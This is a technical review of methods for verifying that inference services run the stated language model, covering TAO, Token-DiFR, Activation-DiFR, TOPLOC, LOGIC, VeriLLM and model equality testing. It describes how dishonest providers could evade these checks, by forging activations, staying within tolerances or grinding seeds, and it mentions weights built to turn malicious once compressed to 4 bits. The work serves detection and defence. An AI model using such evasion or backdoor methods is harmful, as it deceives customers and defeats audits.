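*Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes TAO, a protocol that fixes each operator's input before checking its output. This keeps error bounds from multiplying across operators and reduces Kᴸ combinations of kernels to K × L checks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) contrasts TAO with Verde, which also narrows a dispute to one operator but requires bitwise identical results.

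Before anyone uses the model, its owner commits to the weights and to the graph, which is the list of operators and the connections between them. The owner builds a tree of hashes by hashing each block of weights, then hashing those hashes together in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing any weight would change the root. The provider can later prove that a block belongs to the model by showing only a short chain of hashes. A second tree does the same for the operators.

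The owner also calibrates a tolerance for each operator. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of Nvidia GPU (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For each operator and each pair of GPUs, they recorded percentiles of the absolute and relative differences between matching entries of the two outputs. For each percentile, they kept the largest value from any pair and any input, and multiplied it by 3 as a safety margin. The owner publishes these thresholds along with the root hashes, so nobody can change them during a dispute.

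Limits on percentiles can catch changes that a limit on the maximum alone would miss. Suppose at least half the entries in an operator's output must differ by no more than 3 × 10⁻⁶, and no entry may differ by more than 6 × 10⁻⁵. A provider that shifts every entry by 10⁻⁵ stays under the maximum but exceeds the limit at the median.

### Settling a dispute

To serve a request, the provider runs the model and posts a hash that commits it to the input and output, backed by a deposit. The result stands if nobody challenges it within a set time. Such protocols are called optimistic because they require no further work unless someone objects. A verifier can open a dispute if it reruns the model and its result differs too much from the provider's.

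The provider then divides the graph into consecutive slices and commits to the values that enter and leave each one. The verifier reruns the slices and picks the first whose output differs from the committed values by more than the calibrated thresholds. The provider divides that slice again, and the two repeat the process until one operator is left.

With 2,000 operators and eight slices per round, this takes four rounds. The first round leaves 250 operators, the second at most 32, the third 4 and the fourth 1. Cutting the graph in half each time would take 11 rounds. In their tests, Yao and colleagues found that 8 to 12 slices gave the fastest disputes, because finer divisions save few rounds and need larger proofs.

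At the last operator, both sides agree on the input and disagree only about the output. The verifier computes how far rounding could have moved each entry. It breaks the operator into basic steps and, for a step f with inputs x₁, x₂, … that already have errors ε₁, ε₂, …, uses the rule

error in f ≤ |∂f/∂x₁| × ε₁ + |∂f/∂x₂| × ε₂ + … + u × |f|.

The derivatives measure how strongly the step passes on each earlier error, and the last term is the rounding error the step adds. For softmax, the steps are subtracting the largest logit, taking exponentials, adding them up and dividing by the total. For long sums, the verifier uses either the worst-case bound or a probabilistic bound of about 4u√n.

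If any entry falls outside the bound, the provider must prove that its output is within the bound or lose its deposit. If every entry is within the bound, the verifier can still ask a committee to decide by majority vote. Each member reruns the operator and compares the provider's output with the calibrated thresholds.

If rounding errors are independent and average zero, the probabilistic bound holds for a single sum with a confidence of at least 99.93%. But a matrix product can have millions of entries, and at that confidence level nearly 700 in a million could exceed the bound even if the provider computed them honestly. In practice, honest providers are unlikely to fail the check, because measured errors are usually much smaller than the bound.

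### Cost and tightness

Yao and colleagues tested TAO on an image classifier (ResNet-152), a text classifier (BERT-large), a language model (Qwen3-8B) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion v1-5). On Qwen3-8B, the software settings that TAO requires added 0.3% to the running time, compared with a baseline that also used FP32. A provider that normally serves the model in 16 bits would also need extra computing resources to switch to FP32, or would have to calibrate new thresholds for its usual format.

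In a dispute, the verifier did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as one run of the model. This is far more than the single disputed operator requires, because the first rounds involve rerunning large slices.

On BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, measured differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. For Qwen3-8B, most differences were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while most bounds were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². For ResNet-152, however, both were around 10⁻⁵.

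A dishonest provider could exploit that gap. Yao and colleagues simulated a provider that knows the model and all the tolerances, and shifts internal values by permitted amounts to try to change the final answer. They made 2,500 attempts per model against the theoretical bounds and 1,250 against the calibrated thresholds. For each input, they picked target answers at five levels of difficulty, so the table gives a range of success rates.

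| Model | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound | Calibrated thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4–12.6% | 0.6–2.4% | 0% |

The calibrated thresholds held even when loosened by a factor of 3.

A worst-case bound can also miss a provider saving money by using lower precision. Suppose the provider is supposed to use FP32 but quietly rounds one of the two lists to BF16 before multiplying them. Each product changes by a fraction of a percent, and most of the changes cancel. By a rough calculation, the total of 4,096 random products that average zero typically changes by about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sum of their absolute values. That is within the worst-case bound of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, but many entries would fail the probabilistic bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Yao and colleagues say that undeclared loss of precision typically lands far outside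 the theoretical bounds. That should be true of compression to 4 bits, but the error from 16-bit rounding is closer to the bounds.

### Honest results from unfamiliar hardware

Calibrated thresholds describe the GPUs and software that someone has tested, so honest computation can still exceed them. Yao and colleagues ran 1,000 inputs honestly through the system and none led to a dispute, which is consistent with a true dispute rate of up to about 0.3%. But the inputs came from the same datasets as the calibration, so this is weak evidence about a new chip or software library.

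Cankaya measured a 1 to 5% shift between two CUDA versions, which is at least a thousand times the typical differences that TAO's calibration found. A provider that installed such an update could lose its deposit without having done anything wrong. The calibration also varied only the GPU and the input, not the batch size, so a busy provider would want thresholds that cover its usual batch sizes.

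Yao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest listing the permitted configurations and recalibrating whenever a new one appears.

The theoretical bound needs no such list, because it depends only on the arithmetic and holds for any order of addition. The hardware must still follow the usual rounding rules and meet the maker's stated accuracy for functions such as exponentials. A verifier could investigate any result outside the calibrated thresholds, but penalise the provider only if the result is outside the theoretical bound. TAO is stricter, since a committee can penalise a provider for exceeding the calibrated thresholds alone.

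### Who has to be trusted

A committee can use the calibrated thresholds to decide a dispute only if most of its members are honest. Random selection helps, but if 30% of the possible members are corrupt, a random committee of seven still has a corrupt majority about 13% of the time. A larger committee is safer but takes more computation, because every member reruns the operator.

Yao and colleagues say that members receive fixed pay whatever the verdict, but in their formulas the pay comes from the provider's deposit after a guilty verdict and from users' fees otherwise. Unless the two payments are equal, members have a financial reason to prefer one verdict.

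TAO's verifiers must also be able to rerun the model, so they need its weights. This is not a problem for open models. For a closed model, Yao and colleagues suggest that authorised auditors could check the outputs, but customers would then have to trust the auditors.

Whoever sets a network's weights can also make the tolerances useless. Murray altered a network that recognises handwritten digits, making it add very large constants and later cancel them. Rounding errors grew about a millionfold, while accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Theoretical error bounds and thresholds calibrated on such a network would both grow with the large values.

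### Whether permitted errors add up

A provider could stay within the tolerance at every operator and still change the answer if the small errors add up. An honest provider's errors point in different directions and partly cancel. If 2,000 operators each contribute an error of the same size in a random direction, the total is typically about 45 times one error. A dishonest provider can try to make all the errors point in the same direction, for a total of up to 2,000 times one error.

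Yao and colleagues' figures support the conclusion that permitted errors do not build up enough to close a large gap between the leading token and the target. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that such errors do not build up into a changed answer. On Qwen3-8B, the failed attempts against the basic calibrated thresholds still moved the gap by about 0.8 logits on average, and by more than 2 when the thresholds were three times looser. The attempts failed because the targets were so far behind. Yao and colleagues ranked the possible tokens by their distance from the leader and picked one target at random from each fifth of the ranking. Even in the nearest fifth, the reported percentages imply gaps of about 18 logits.

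The runner-up is usually much closer than that. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports an average gap of 0.70 between the top two logits for the first token that TinyLlama generated. Switching between BF16 and FP16 moved each logit by only about 0.026, and the first token never changed in 100 comparisons. Deliberate changes of the size that Qwen3-8B's thresholds permit might swap the top two tokens fairly often. But they might be less effective when the target is the runner-up, because the logits of similar words tend to move together. Yao and colleagues' experiment didn't test this case, and the two models may differ.

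Near-ties matter more for a language model than for an image classifier, because one changed token can change the rest of the text. Yao and colleagues propose a fixed rule for near-ties, such as always taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. But the rule needs a cut-off for what counts as a near-tie. If it applies to gaps below 0.01, one honest run may compute a gap of 0.0099 and another a gap of 0.0101, and they can still choose different tokens. The rule therefore moves the disagreement from gaps near zero to gaps near 0.01. To avoid rejecting honest providers, a verifier has to accept either token when the gap is that close to the cut-off, which leaves the choice to the provider.

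## Checking generated text with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues propose Token-DiFR, which measures how far each token was from being the verifier's own choice and averages the result over many tokens. This method does not need a near-tie cut-off at each token. It works even on text sampled at random, provided that the provider and the verifier use the same random seed.

### Sampling with Gumbel noise

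The Gumbel-Max trick picks the token with the largest ℓ + T·z (logit plus temperature times noise). The noise z must follow the Gumbel distribution for each token to be picked with its softmax probability. The software can generate z by drawing E from the exponential distribution and computing z = −ln E.

The token with the largest ℓ + T·z also has the largest ℓ/T − ln E, and so the smallest E / exp(ℓ/T). This last quantity is a random waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of exp(ℓ/T). The chance that a given token's event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the tokens' rates, which is the token's softmax probability.

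A shared seed gives both parties the same noise, so only their logits can differ. Before sampling a token, the software may apply top-k filtering, which keeps the k most probable tokens, or top-p filtering, which keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

### The margin at each position

The verifier replays the provider's whole answer in one pass, which gives it the logits at every position. At each position it regenerates the noise from the seed, applies the filters and finds the token v with the highest score. If the provider returned token c, the margin is

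margin = (ℓ(v) + T·z(v)) − (ℓ(c) + T·z(c)).

The margin is zero when v and c are the same token and grows as c's score falls further below v's. Because T multiplies the noise and not the logits, margins are in the same units at every temperature.

Here is an example with three tokens and a temperature of 1.

| Token | Logit | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.38 | 2.28 |
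| C | −1.0 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

The verifier picks A. If the provider returned B, the margin is 0.02, which rounding could explain, since TinyLlama's logits shift by about 0.026 between BF16 and FP16. If the provider returned C, the margin is 3.2, which is too large for rounding to explain, so something else must have differed, such as the model, the seed or the temperature.

With the seed, the verifier expects A and might accept B. Without it, the verifier could conclude much less. Softmax gives A a probability of 51%, B 46% and C 2.5%, so even an honest provider would return C about once in 40 draws.

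### Clipping and averaging

If the verifier's filter removed the token that the provider returned, Token-DiFR sets the margin to infinity. This happens in honest runs too, because rounding can change whether a token passes the filter. When an A100 ran the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly, a verifier using an H200 filtered out 0.11% of its tokens. A sample of a few thousand tokens would almost always contain at least one such token, which would make the sample's average margin infinite.

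Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap each margin at a maximum, Δ:

clipped margin = min(margin, Δ).

Δ is set from the margins of honest runs, for example as the value that only one honest token in 1,000 exceeds. A good choice of Δ could cut the number of tokens needed to detect a fault by more than a factor of five. The verifier then averages the clipped margins over a batch of tokens and compares the result with the averages from trusted runs.

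Filters probably also cause some large finite margins in honest runs. If a token with very high noise is just inside the verifier's filter but just outside the provider's, the verifier picks that token, perhaps by a wide margin, even though the verifier's and provider's logits barely differ. On Llama 3.1 8B, about one honest token in 10,000 had a margin above 1.6 to 1.9, depending on the set-up. A filter can't explain the margin of 3.2 in the three-token example, because A is the most probable token and filters never remove the most probable token.

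### How often honest tokens match

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each set-up answered 2,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens each, sampling at temperature 1 with top-k 50 and top-p 0.95. The verifier ran vLLM in BF16 on an H200. Some providers were honest but used an A100, split the model across four GPUs or ran Hugging Face's software. Others broke the specification in one respect.

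On the two 8-billion-parameter models, every honest set-up matched the verifier on about 99% of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues give a general figure of over 98%, but some honest set-ups of Qwen3-30B-A3B matched less often than that. The mean margins below exclude tokens that the verifier's filter removed.

| Provider's set-up for Qwen3-30B-A3B | Exact matches | Mean margin | Tokens outside the filter |
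|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the verifier's | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| H200s, model split across four | 98% | 0.00 | 0.11% |
| A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.11% |
| Hugging Face software | 95% | 0.06 | 0.24% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.40% |
| Stored attention values in 8 bits | 96% | 0.02 | 0.40% |
| Weights in 4 bits | 93% | 0.05 | 1.14% |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 | 0.01% |

Even with the wrong seed, 85% of tokens matched, because one token is usually so probable that the noise rarely changes the choice. A match rate in the nineties is therefore only 5 to 15 percentage points higher than the rate with the wrong seed.

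The honest Hugging Face run had a slightly larger mean margin than the 4-bit model. The capped average still separates them because it counts every token outside the filter as the full cap, Δ. With Δ = 5, the averages would be roughly 0.07 for Hugging Face and 0.11 for the 4-bit model.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found a similar pattern on four models. Fewer than 2% of honest tokens differed from the verifier's choice, mostly in near-ties, but on three of the models most complete answers contained at least one difference. The two mixture-of-experts models had several times as many mismatched tokens as the other two. They hypothesize that expert routing is the cause, but the models also differed in other ways. Their monitor builds on the same replay and combines evidence across answers, so it can run indefinitely.

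### How much text the verifier needs

To measure detection, Karvonen and colleagues compared batches of tokens from honest and faulty set-ups. They report the AUC, the chance that a random faulty batch scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with an honest sample that combines vLLM runs on A100s and H200s.

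| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention values | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph. A verifier that must keep false accusations rare needs more text. When they considered only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, the AUC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

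Token-DiFR did no better than guessing at detecting a temperature of 1.1 under that 1% limit, even with 10,000 tokens. Some algebra shows why the temperature change leaves so little trace. A provider at temperature 1.1 returns c instead of v only if

ℓ(c) + 1.1·z(c) ≥ ℓ(v) + 1.1·z(v).

Rearranging this gives a margin at temperature 1 of at most 0.1 × (z(c) − z(v)). The noise values rarely differ by more than a few units, so the margin is usually a few tenths at most. Honest A100 runs often had larger margins, and they matched the verifier on fewer tokens than the H200 with the wrong temperature did.

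The problem comes from pooling runs from different GPUs. When Karvonen and colleagues compared the faulty runs only with honest runs on the verifier's own set-up, they could detect the temperature change within a few thousand tokens. Adding the Hugging Face runs to the pool made detection even harder, and 8-bit attention values also became hard to detect. The two smaller models behaved almost identically on all the hardware and software, so pooling hardly affected their results.

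The average margin can also miss rare faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the sampler ignore the logits 1% of the time and pick one of the two most probable tokens at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with pooled hardware, the average margin did not separate these runs from honest ones. When they set all margins below the 99.99th percentile of honest runs to zero, so that only very large ones counted, they detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

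Token-DiFR detected the 4-bit model whose adjusted temperature had let it pass the test based on average scores. The adjustment doesn't make the 4-bit model choose the same tokens as the original model under the same noise.

### Auditing public services at temperature zero

At temperature zero the noise disappears, and the margin is the gap between the highest logit and the logit of the returned token. The two parties then don't need a shared seed, so anyone with the weights can request greedy answers through a public service and replay them.

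In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each the same 2,000 prompts and scored about 500,000 tokens per company against their own BF16 copy of the model. For comparison, they also scored their own runs with 8-bit weights, 8-bit attention values and 4-bit weights.

Groq's score fell between those of BF16 and 8-bit attention values, which fits its advertised near-BF16 service. Silicon Flow's was close to that of 8-bit weights, which it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template (the text that software adds around a user's messages) with an older system prompt, so their models were answering a slightly different prompt from the one the verifier replayed. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably accounts for much of the difference, but they did not measure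 how much. These two providers' high scores are therefore not evidence of worse answers.

*Token Arena* (2026) turns such audits into an ongoing benchmark. It compares each service's token probabilities at temperature zero with those of the model maker's own service, on 1,024 fixed prompts. It labels services that score below 95 out of 100 "quantized or modified". If template differences can raise Token-DiFR scores, they could probably also cause a service with unmodified weights to get this label. For open models that their makers don't serve, the reference is the best available full-precision service, which could have faults of its own.

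Other evidence suggests that services often depart from the stated model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial Llama services gave outputs statistically incompatible with the reference weights.

A temperature-zero audit can catch accidental faults, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for everything else. A shared seed makes this riskier because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, it lets the verifier check any logged request afterwards, so the provider doesn't know in advance which ones the verifier will check.

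### Honest services in 4-bit precision

*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tests Token-DiFR against a more elaborate attack, which Egashira and colleagues described in 2024. The attacker prepares weights that match a clean model at full precision but produce malicious behaviour, such as vulnerable code, once compressed to 4 bits.

When Token-DiFR used a full-precision reference, it flagged honest 4-bit services as well as malicious ones, on three small models and with two compression methods. The proposed fix is to calibrate the test on a clean model compressed the same way as the served model. With this change, the test flagged every malicious model and no clean ones.

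These false alarms come more from the choice of reference than from the margin. A 4-bit service should fail if the specification requires BF16. If the specification permits 4-bit weights, the verifier needs a 4-bit baseline to detect any other change.

### What a low average says about one output

A low average means that most of the provider's tokens were the reference run's choices or close to them, but it doesn't establish whether a particular output is in the admissible set. A margin of 0.02 shows that a small change in the logits would produce the returned token. The verifier hasn't found a permitted schedule that causes this change, and the permitted schedules might all produce the other token.

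A provider might also change a single token without being detected. In a 10,000-token sample with margins capped at 4, the change raises the average margin by at most 0.0004. Checking the largest margins might not reveal it either, because in the honest A100 run about 10 tokens in 10,000 had margins above 4 and another 11 fell outside the verifier's filter. The altered token would be much easier to spot if the provider used the verifier's set-up, where only about one honest token in 10,000 had a margin above 0.91.

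Single altered words matter most to an inspector looking for hidden messages. Cankaya argues that statistical checks can limit how much information a provider hides in its outputs but can't reduce the amount to zero.

### Weights, sampler and seed

Like TAO, Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so it suits open models and companies that check their own servers.

The verifier also has to know exactly how the provider turns random numbers into tokens. Hugging Face's software, for example, lays the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a single random number u, and picks the token whose interval contains u, instead of using Gumbel noise. In the three-token example, A covers 0 to 0.512 and B covers 0.512 to 0.974. If u is 0.515, the software picks B, but a slight change in the probabilities could make it pick A.

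Karvonen and colleagues offer a separate score for this sampler. They treat u as slightly uncertain and calculate how likely it is to fall in the returned token's interval. For samplers with no convenient formula, they suggest adding small random errors to the logits, rerunning the sampler about 1,000 times and counting how often it returns the same token as the provider. They would prefer providers to adopt a common sampler, which is usually only a few dozen lines of code.

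A provider that chooses the seed can pick its favourite among many honest answers, and can sometimes justify a dishonest one. In the three-token example, a provider could find a seed that justifies returning C after about 40 tries. Justifying 20 such tokens in a row with a single seed would take about 10³² tries, so false justification is mainly a danger for short answers. Customers can prevent both problems by sending their own random seed with each request, which vLLM already allows.

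### Speculative decoding

Many providers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. In an example from vLLM (2026), the draft model continues a text with "sunny and warm outside". The main model accepts "sunny" and "and" but replaces "warm" with "clear". The engine discards "outside" because it followed a rejected word.

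With random sampling, the standard speculative decoding algorithm preserves the main model's probabilities. If the draft model gives a token probability p and the main model gives it q, the engine accepts the token with probability q/p, or always if q is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(q − p, 0). Suppose the draft model proposes X 80% of the time and Y 20%, while the main model's probabilities are 60% and 40%. The engine accepts three quarters of the X proposals and all of the Y proposals, and replaces each rejected X with Y, so it outputs X 60% of the time and Y 40%.

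The probabilities are still right, but the same seed can now lead to a different token because the result also depends on the draft. In an experiment from *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024), a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave three different answers to one question, depending on the draft model. A verifier that replayed only the main model with ordinary Gumbel noise would find large margins in honestly generated text.

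Karvonen and colleagues propose a fix but did not test it because the version of vLLM they used did not support speculative decoding. The provider would record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement, or a bonus token, which the main model adds after accepting the whole draft. The verifier would then run both models over the text and calculate how likely each token was, given the seed and the record. Other versions of speculative decoding have different rules and would need their own checks.

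vLLM now supports speculative decoding, and a newer feature makes the process more variable. According to vLLM (2026), the engine can decide at each step how much of a draft to check, because rejected tokens waste more useful computation when the batch is large. A verifier following Karvonen and colleagues' proposal might therefore also need to know where each round of drafting ended.

Some ways of generating random numbers can remove part of this difficulty. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes a system that computes every random number from the request's seed and the token's position in the text, with separate streams for proposing, accepting and sampling tokens. Different GPUs can reproduce the same numbers without exchanging them, regardless of how the engine groups its drafts, and a verifier with the seed could do the same.

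Greedy decoding avoids the problem because the engine keeps a proposed token only if it has the main model's highest logit. The drafter-invariant method in *Coupling without Communication* extends this to random sampling by using the same Gumbel noise for both models. The draft model proposes its highest-scoring token, and the engine keeps it only if the main model, with the same noise, also ranks it first. Otherwise the engine uses the main model's choice. With this method, the Gemma model gave the same answer with every draft model. A verifier could check the text with the ordinary margin formula, without the draft model or a record of which tokens the engine accepted.

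## Checking without a shared seed

Many services choose their own random seeds and keep them secret, so a verifier can't work out which token the model should have picked at each step. The provider can instead send some of the numbers the model computed along the way, for the verifier to compare with its own. Or the verifier can send the service many requests and compare the answers, as a group, with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

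### Fingerprints of the last layer

A language model's last layer produces a few thousand numbers, called activations, at each position in a text, and the model calculates the logits from them. A verifier that replays the text gets the same activations, apart from rounding, and doesn't need a seed. Sending them all would take a lot of bandwidth. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 4,096 activations per token, which take up 8 kilobytes in BF16.

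*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposed sending only the 128 largest activations for every 32 tokens. An activation near zero is often the difference between two large numbers, so rounding can change most of its digits, while a large activation barely changes. In a test on 2,000 prompts, the exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale) matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

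The provider would normally have to send each activation's position as well as its value. TOPLOC avoids sending the positions by fitting a polynomial to the activations and sending only its coefficients. This works because exactly one polynomial of degree at most k − 1 passes through k points. With two points, the polynomial is a straight line. If the largest activations were 10 at position 3 and 18 at position 7, the line would be y = 2x + 4, and the provider would send only the 2 and the 4. A verifier whose own largest activations are at positions 3 and 7 puts those positions into the formula and gets back 10 and 18. With 128 points, the provider sends 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each and one extra number for decoding them, for a total of 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.

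The verifier replays the text in one pass, finds its own 128 largest activations and compares them with the polynomial's values. It rejects the output if too many exponents differ or if the remaining digits are too far apart.

In Ong and colleagues' tests, TOPLOC caught every switch of model, every hidden change to the prompt and every BF16 run passed off as FP32. It never rejected an honest run, even when the provider and verifier used different GPUs or attention kernels. But the changes it caught were all large. In preliminary tests the gap between BF16 and FP8 was small, and Ong and colleagues warn that a verifier may need the provider's exact set-up to tell them apart. Karvonen and colleagues criticise TOPLOC's single set of thresholds for missing compressed weights. When they fitted a threshold to each model instead, TOPLOC's fingerprints revealed 4-bit weights within a few tokens.

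### Random mixtures of activations

Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, combines all the activations instead of picking the largest. The provider and verifier use an agreed seed, which is not used to choose tokens, to generate a random matrix P with k rows at right angles to each other. The provider multiplies its activations a by P and sends the k results, at one byte each. The verifier does the same multiplication with its own activations â and computes the distance ‖Pa − Pâ‖.

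Each of the k numbers is a weighted sum of every activation, so a change to any activation affects nearly all of them. With D activations, the mixing multiplies a typical distance by about √(k/D). For D = 4,096 and k = 16, distances shrink to about a sixteenth. Differences from honest and dishonest computation shrink alike, so a large difference still stands out.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997. Under the 1% limit on false accusations, the AUC was 0.985 for two tokens and 1.000 for four. Token-DiFR, which uses a shared seed, needed about 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000. Compressed weights change the activations at every position but usually leave the chosen token the same.

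Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC. It needed 0.31 bytes per token to detect 8-bit attention values in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 0.63. Either method can get below one byte per token by fingerprinting only some of the tokens. In the harder case of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an A100 provider and an H200 verifier, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

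Both methods require the verifier to replay the text. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *TensorCommitments*. The provider commits to its activations using polynomials in several variables, and the verifier asks it to reveal values from a few chosen layers. On LLaMA2, the overhead relative to inference was 0.97% for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment doesn't prove where the values came from.

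### Log-probabilities at sampled positions

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check that works with unmodified serving software. Singh's company, Inference.net, runs a network in which any GPU owner can serve requests. For each generated token, the provider returns the log-probabilities (logarithms of the softmax probabilities) of the most likely candidates. With 20 candidates, this takes 25 to 31 bytes per token after compression.

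The verifier picks 10 random positions in the answer and recomputes the log-probabilities there. Singh describes this as 10 single-token calculations, but each one needs the stored attention values for all the earlier text, so the verifier must also process that text once. The verifier then keeps the candidates that appear in both lists, pools their log-probabilities over all 10 positions and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which converts the largest gap between two cumulative distributions into a p-value. LOGIC accepts the provider if the p-value is at least 0.95.

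That threshold works because the provider's and verifier's samples aren't independent. Both parties compute log-probabilities for the same tokens in the same text, so an honest provider's values nearly coincide with the verifier's. If the samples were independent draws from the same distribution, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold would reject 95% of honest providers. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 10 candidates at each of 40 positions, honest providers had p-values above 0.999. A provider using FP8 weights had a p-value of about 0.15, and one using a 1-billion-parameter model had a p-value of about 0.006.

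### VeriLLM

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds a comparison of activations into a full protocol for a network whose members don't trust each other. Each worker holds one slice of the model's layers. For every slice, a scheduler uses publicly checkable random numbers to pick one worker to run the request and several others to verify the result.

During generation, each worker signs a hash of its activations and sends the activations to the scheduler, which passes them to the next slice. Afterwards, each verifier receives its slice's inputs for the whole text and recomputes the slice's outputs in one pass. The verifier commits to its result for the last token before it sees the provider's activations. It then compares those activations with its own and submits a sealed verdict.

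A verifier could save work by always approving. To prevent this, the scheduler picks random entries from the last token's activations, and a program on a blockchain compares the values that each verifier reveals. Verifiers that fail this check lose part of a deposit. Workers receive the same kind of data whether they are serving a customer or checking another worker, so they can't easily tell which they are doing.

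Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% as much compute as inference, but they publish no timings to support this. By Karvonen and colleagues' figure of 3 to 5 times the throughput, a replay would take 20 to 33% as much. The 1% also appears to be for one verifier, so a committee of six would need six times as much compute. The protocol also moves a lot of data. For Qwen2.5-7B, it sends 3,584 activations per token, or about 7 kilobytes at 16 bits each, every time the text passes from one slice to the next.

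The published test compares an Apple M4 with an Nvidia RTX 5090 on that one model. Among activations whose exponents matched, 80.7% of the remaining digits agreed closely when both devices ran the right model, but only 23.8% did when the provider ran a compressed version. The two cases are easy to tell apart, but the acceptance rule requires more than 80%, so the run with the right model only just passed.

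### Running a model on a text it did not write

Activations depend on the text up to that point, no matter who or what wrote it. A provider could copy a page from an encyclopedia, run the agreed model over it once and send the resulting activations. They would match the verifier's even though the model did not write the page. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call such fingerprints proof of "reconstructability" rather than of authentic generation.

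In the paper's own results, with false accusations limited to 1%, Activation-DiFR did no better than guessing at detecting a wrong random seed or a temperature of 1.1, with either one token or 16. Both faults affect which tokens the sampler picks, but not the activations for a fixed text.

A provider can exploit this to save money by generating the answer with a small model and then running the large one over the finished text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the forger gains little because it still has to run the correct model. The forger does need enough memory to hold that model, but a single pass over the text takes much less GPU time than generating it. The verifier runs the same pass, so making verification cheaper also makes forgery cheaper. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one and the pass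 costs 20 to 33% as much as generation, the forgery costs 30 to 43% as much as an honest answer. If the pass costs 1%, as Wang and colleagues estimate, the forgery costs 11%.

TOPLOC takes fingerprints throughout the generated text. Singh wrongly says that it checks only the prompt, and presents LOGIC as a solution because it checks the answer. LOGIC catches a provider that generates with a small model and sends the small model's log-probabilities. It would not catch a provider that generates with the small model, then runs the finished text through the large model and sends the large model's log-probabilities, because they would be correct at every position. Singh describes no test of how the provider chose the tokens.

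Wang and colleagues require the verifiers holding the model's last slice to check that the token they predict is the one the provider returned. With greedy decoding, this checks how the text was generated, since a forged text would have to match the large model's first choice at every token. With random sampling, the verifier can't predict the token unless it knows the seed. Even then, it would have to allow for the few tokens on which honest runs differ.

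Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking the model with Activation-DiFR and the sampling with Token-DiFR, but Token-DiFR requires a shared seed. If no seed is available, they suggest measuring how probable the returned tokens are under the agreed model. This method needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as compressed weights, and a dishonest provider can evade it by adjusting the temperature.

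### Comparing two sets of answers

Fingerprints require the provider's cooperation. Without it, an outside customer can still test whether a service's answers are plausible as a group. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, comparing a sample from the service with one from a trusted copy of the model. The paper's results are dated because they cover Llama 3 and 3.1 models and services from the summer of 2024, but later work builds on the method.

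The test uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given some measure of how similar two answers are,

MMD = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the service's sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the similarity is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. The reference model answers "yes" 70% of the time and the service answers "yes" 90% of the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.58, two service answers agree with probability 0.82, and a reference answer agrees with a service answer with probability 0.66. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If the service also answered "yes" 70% of the time, the MMD would be 0.

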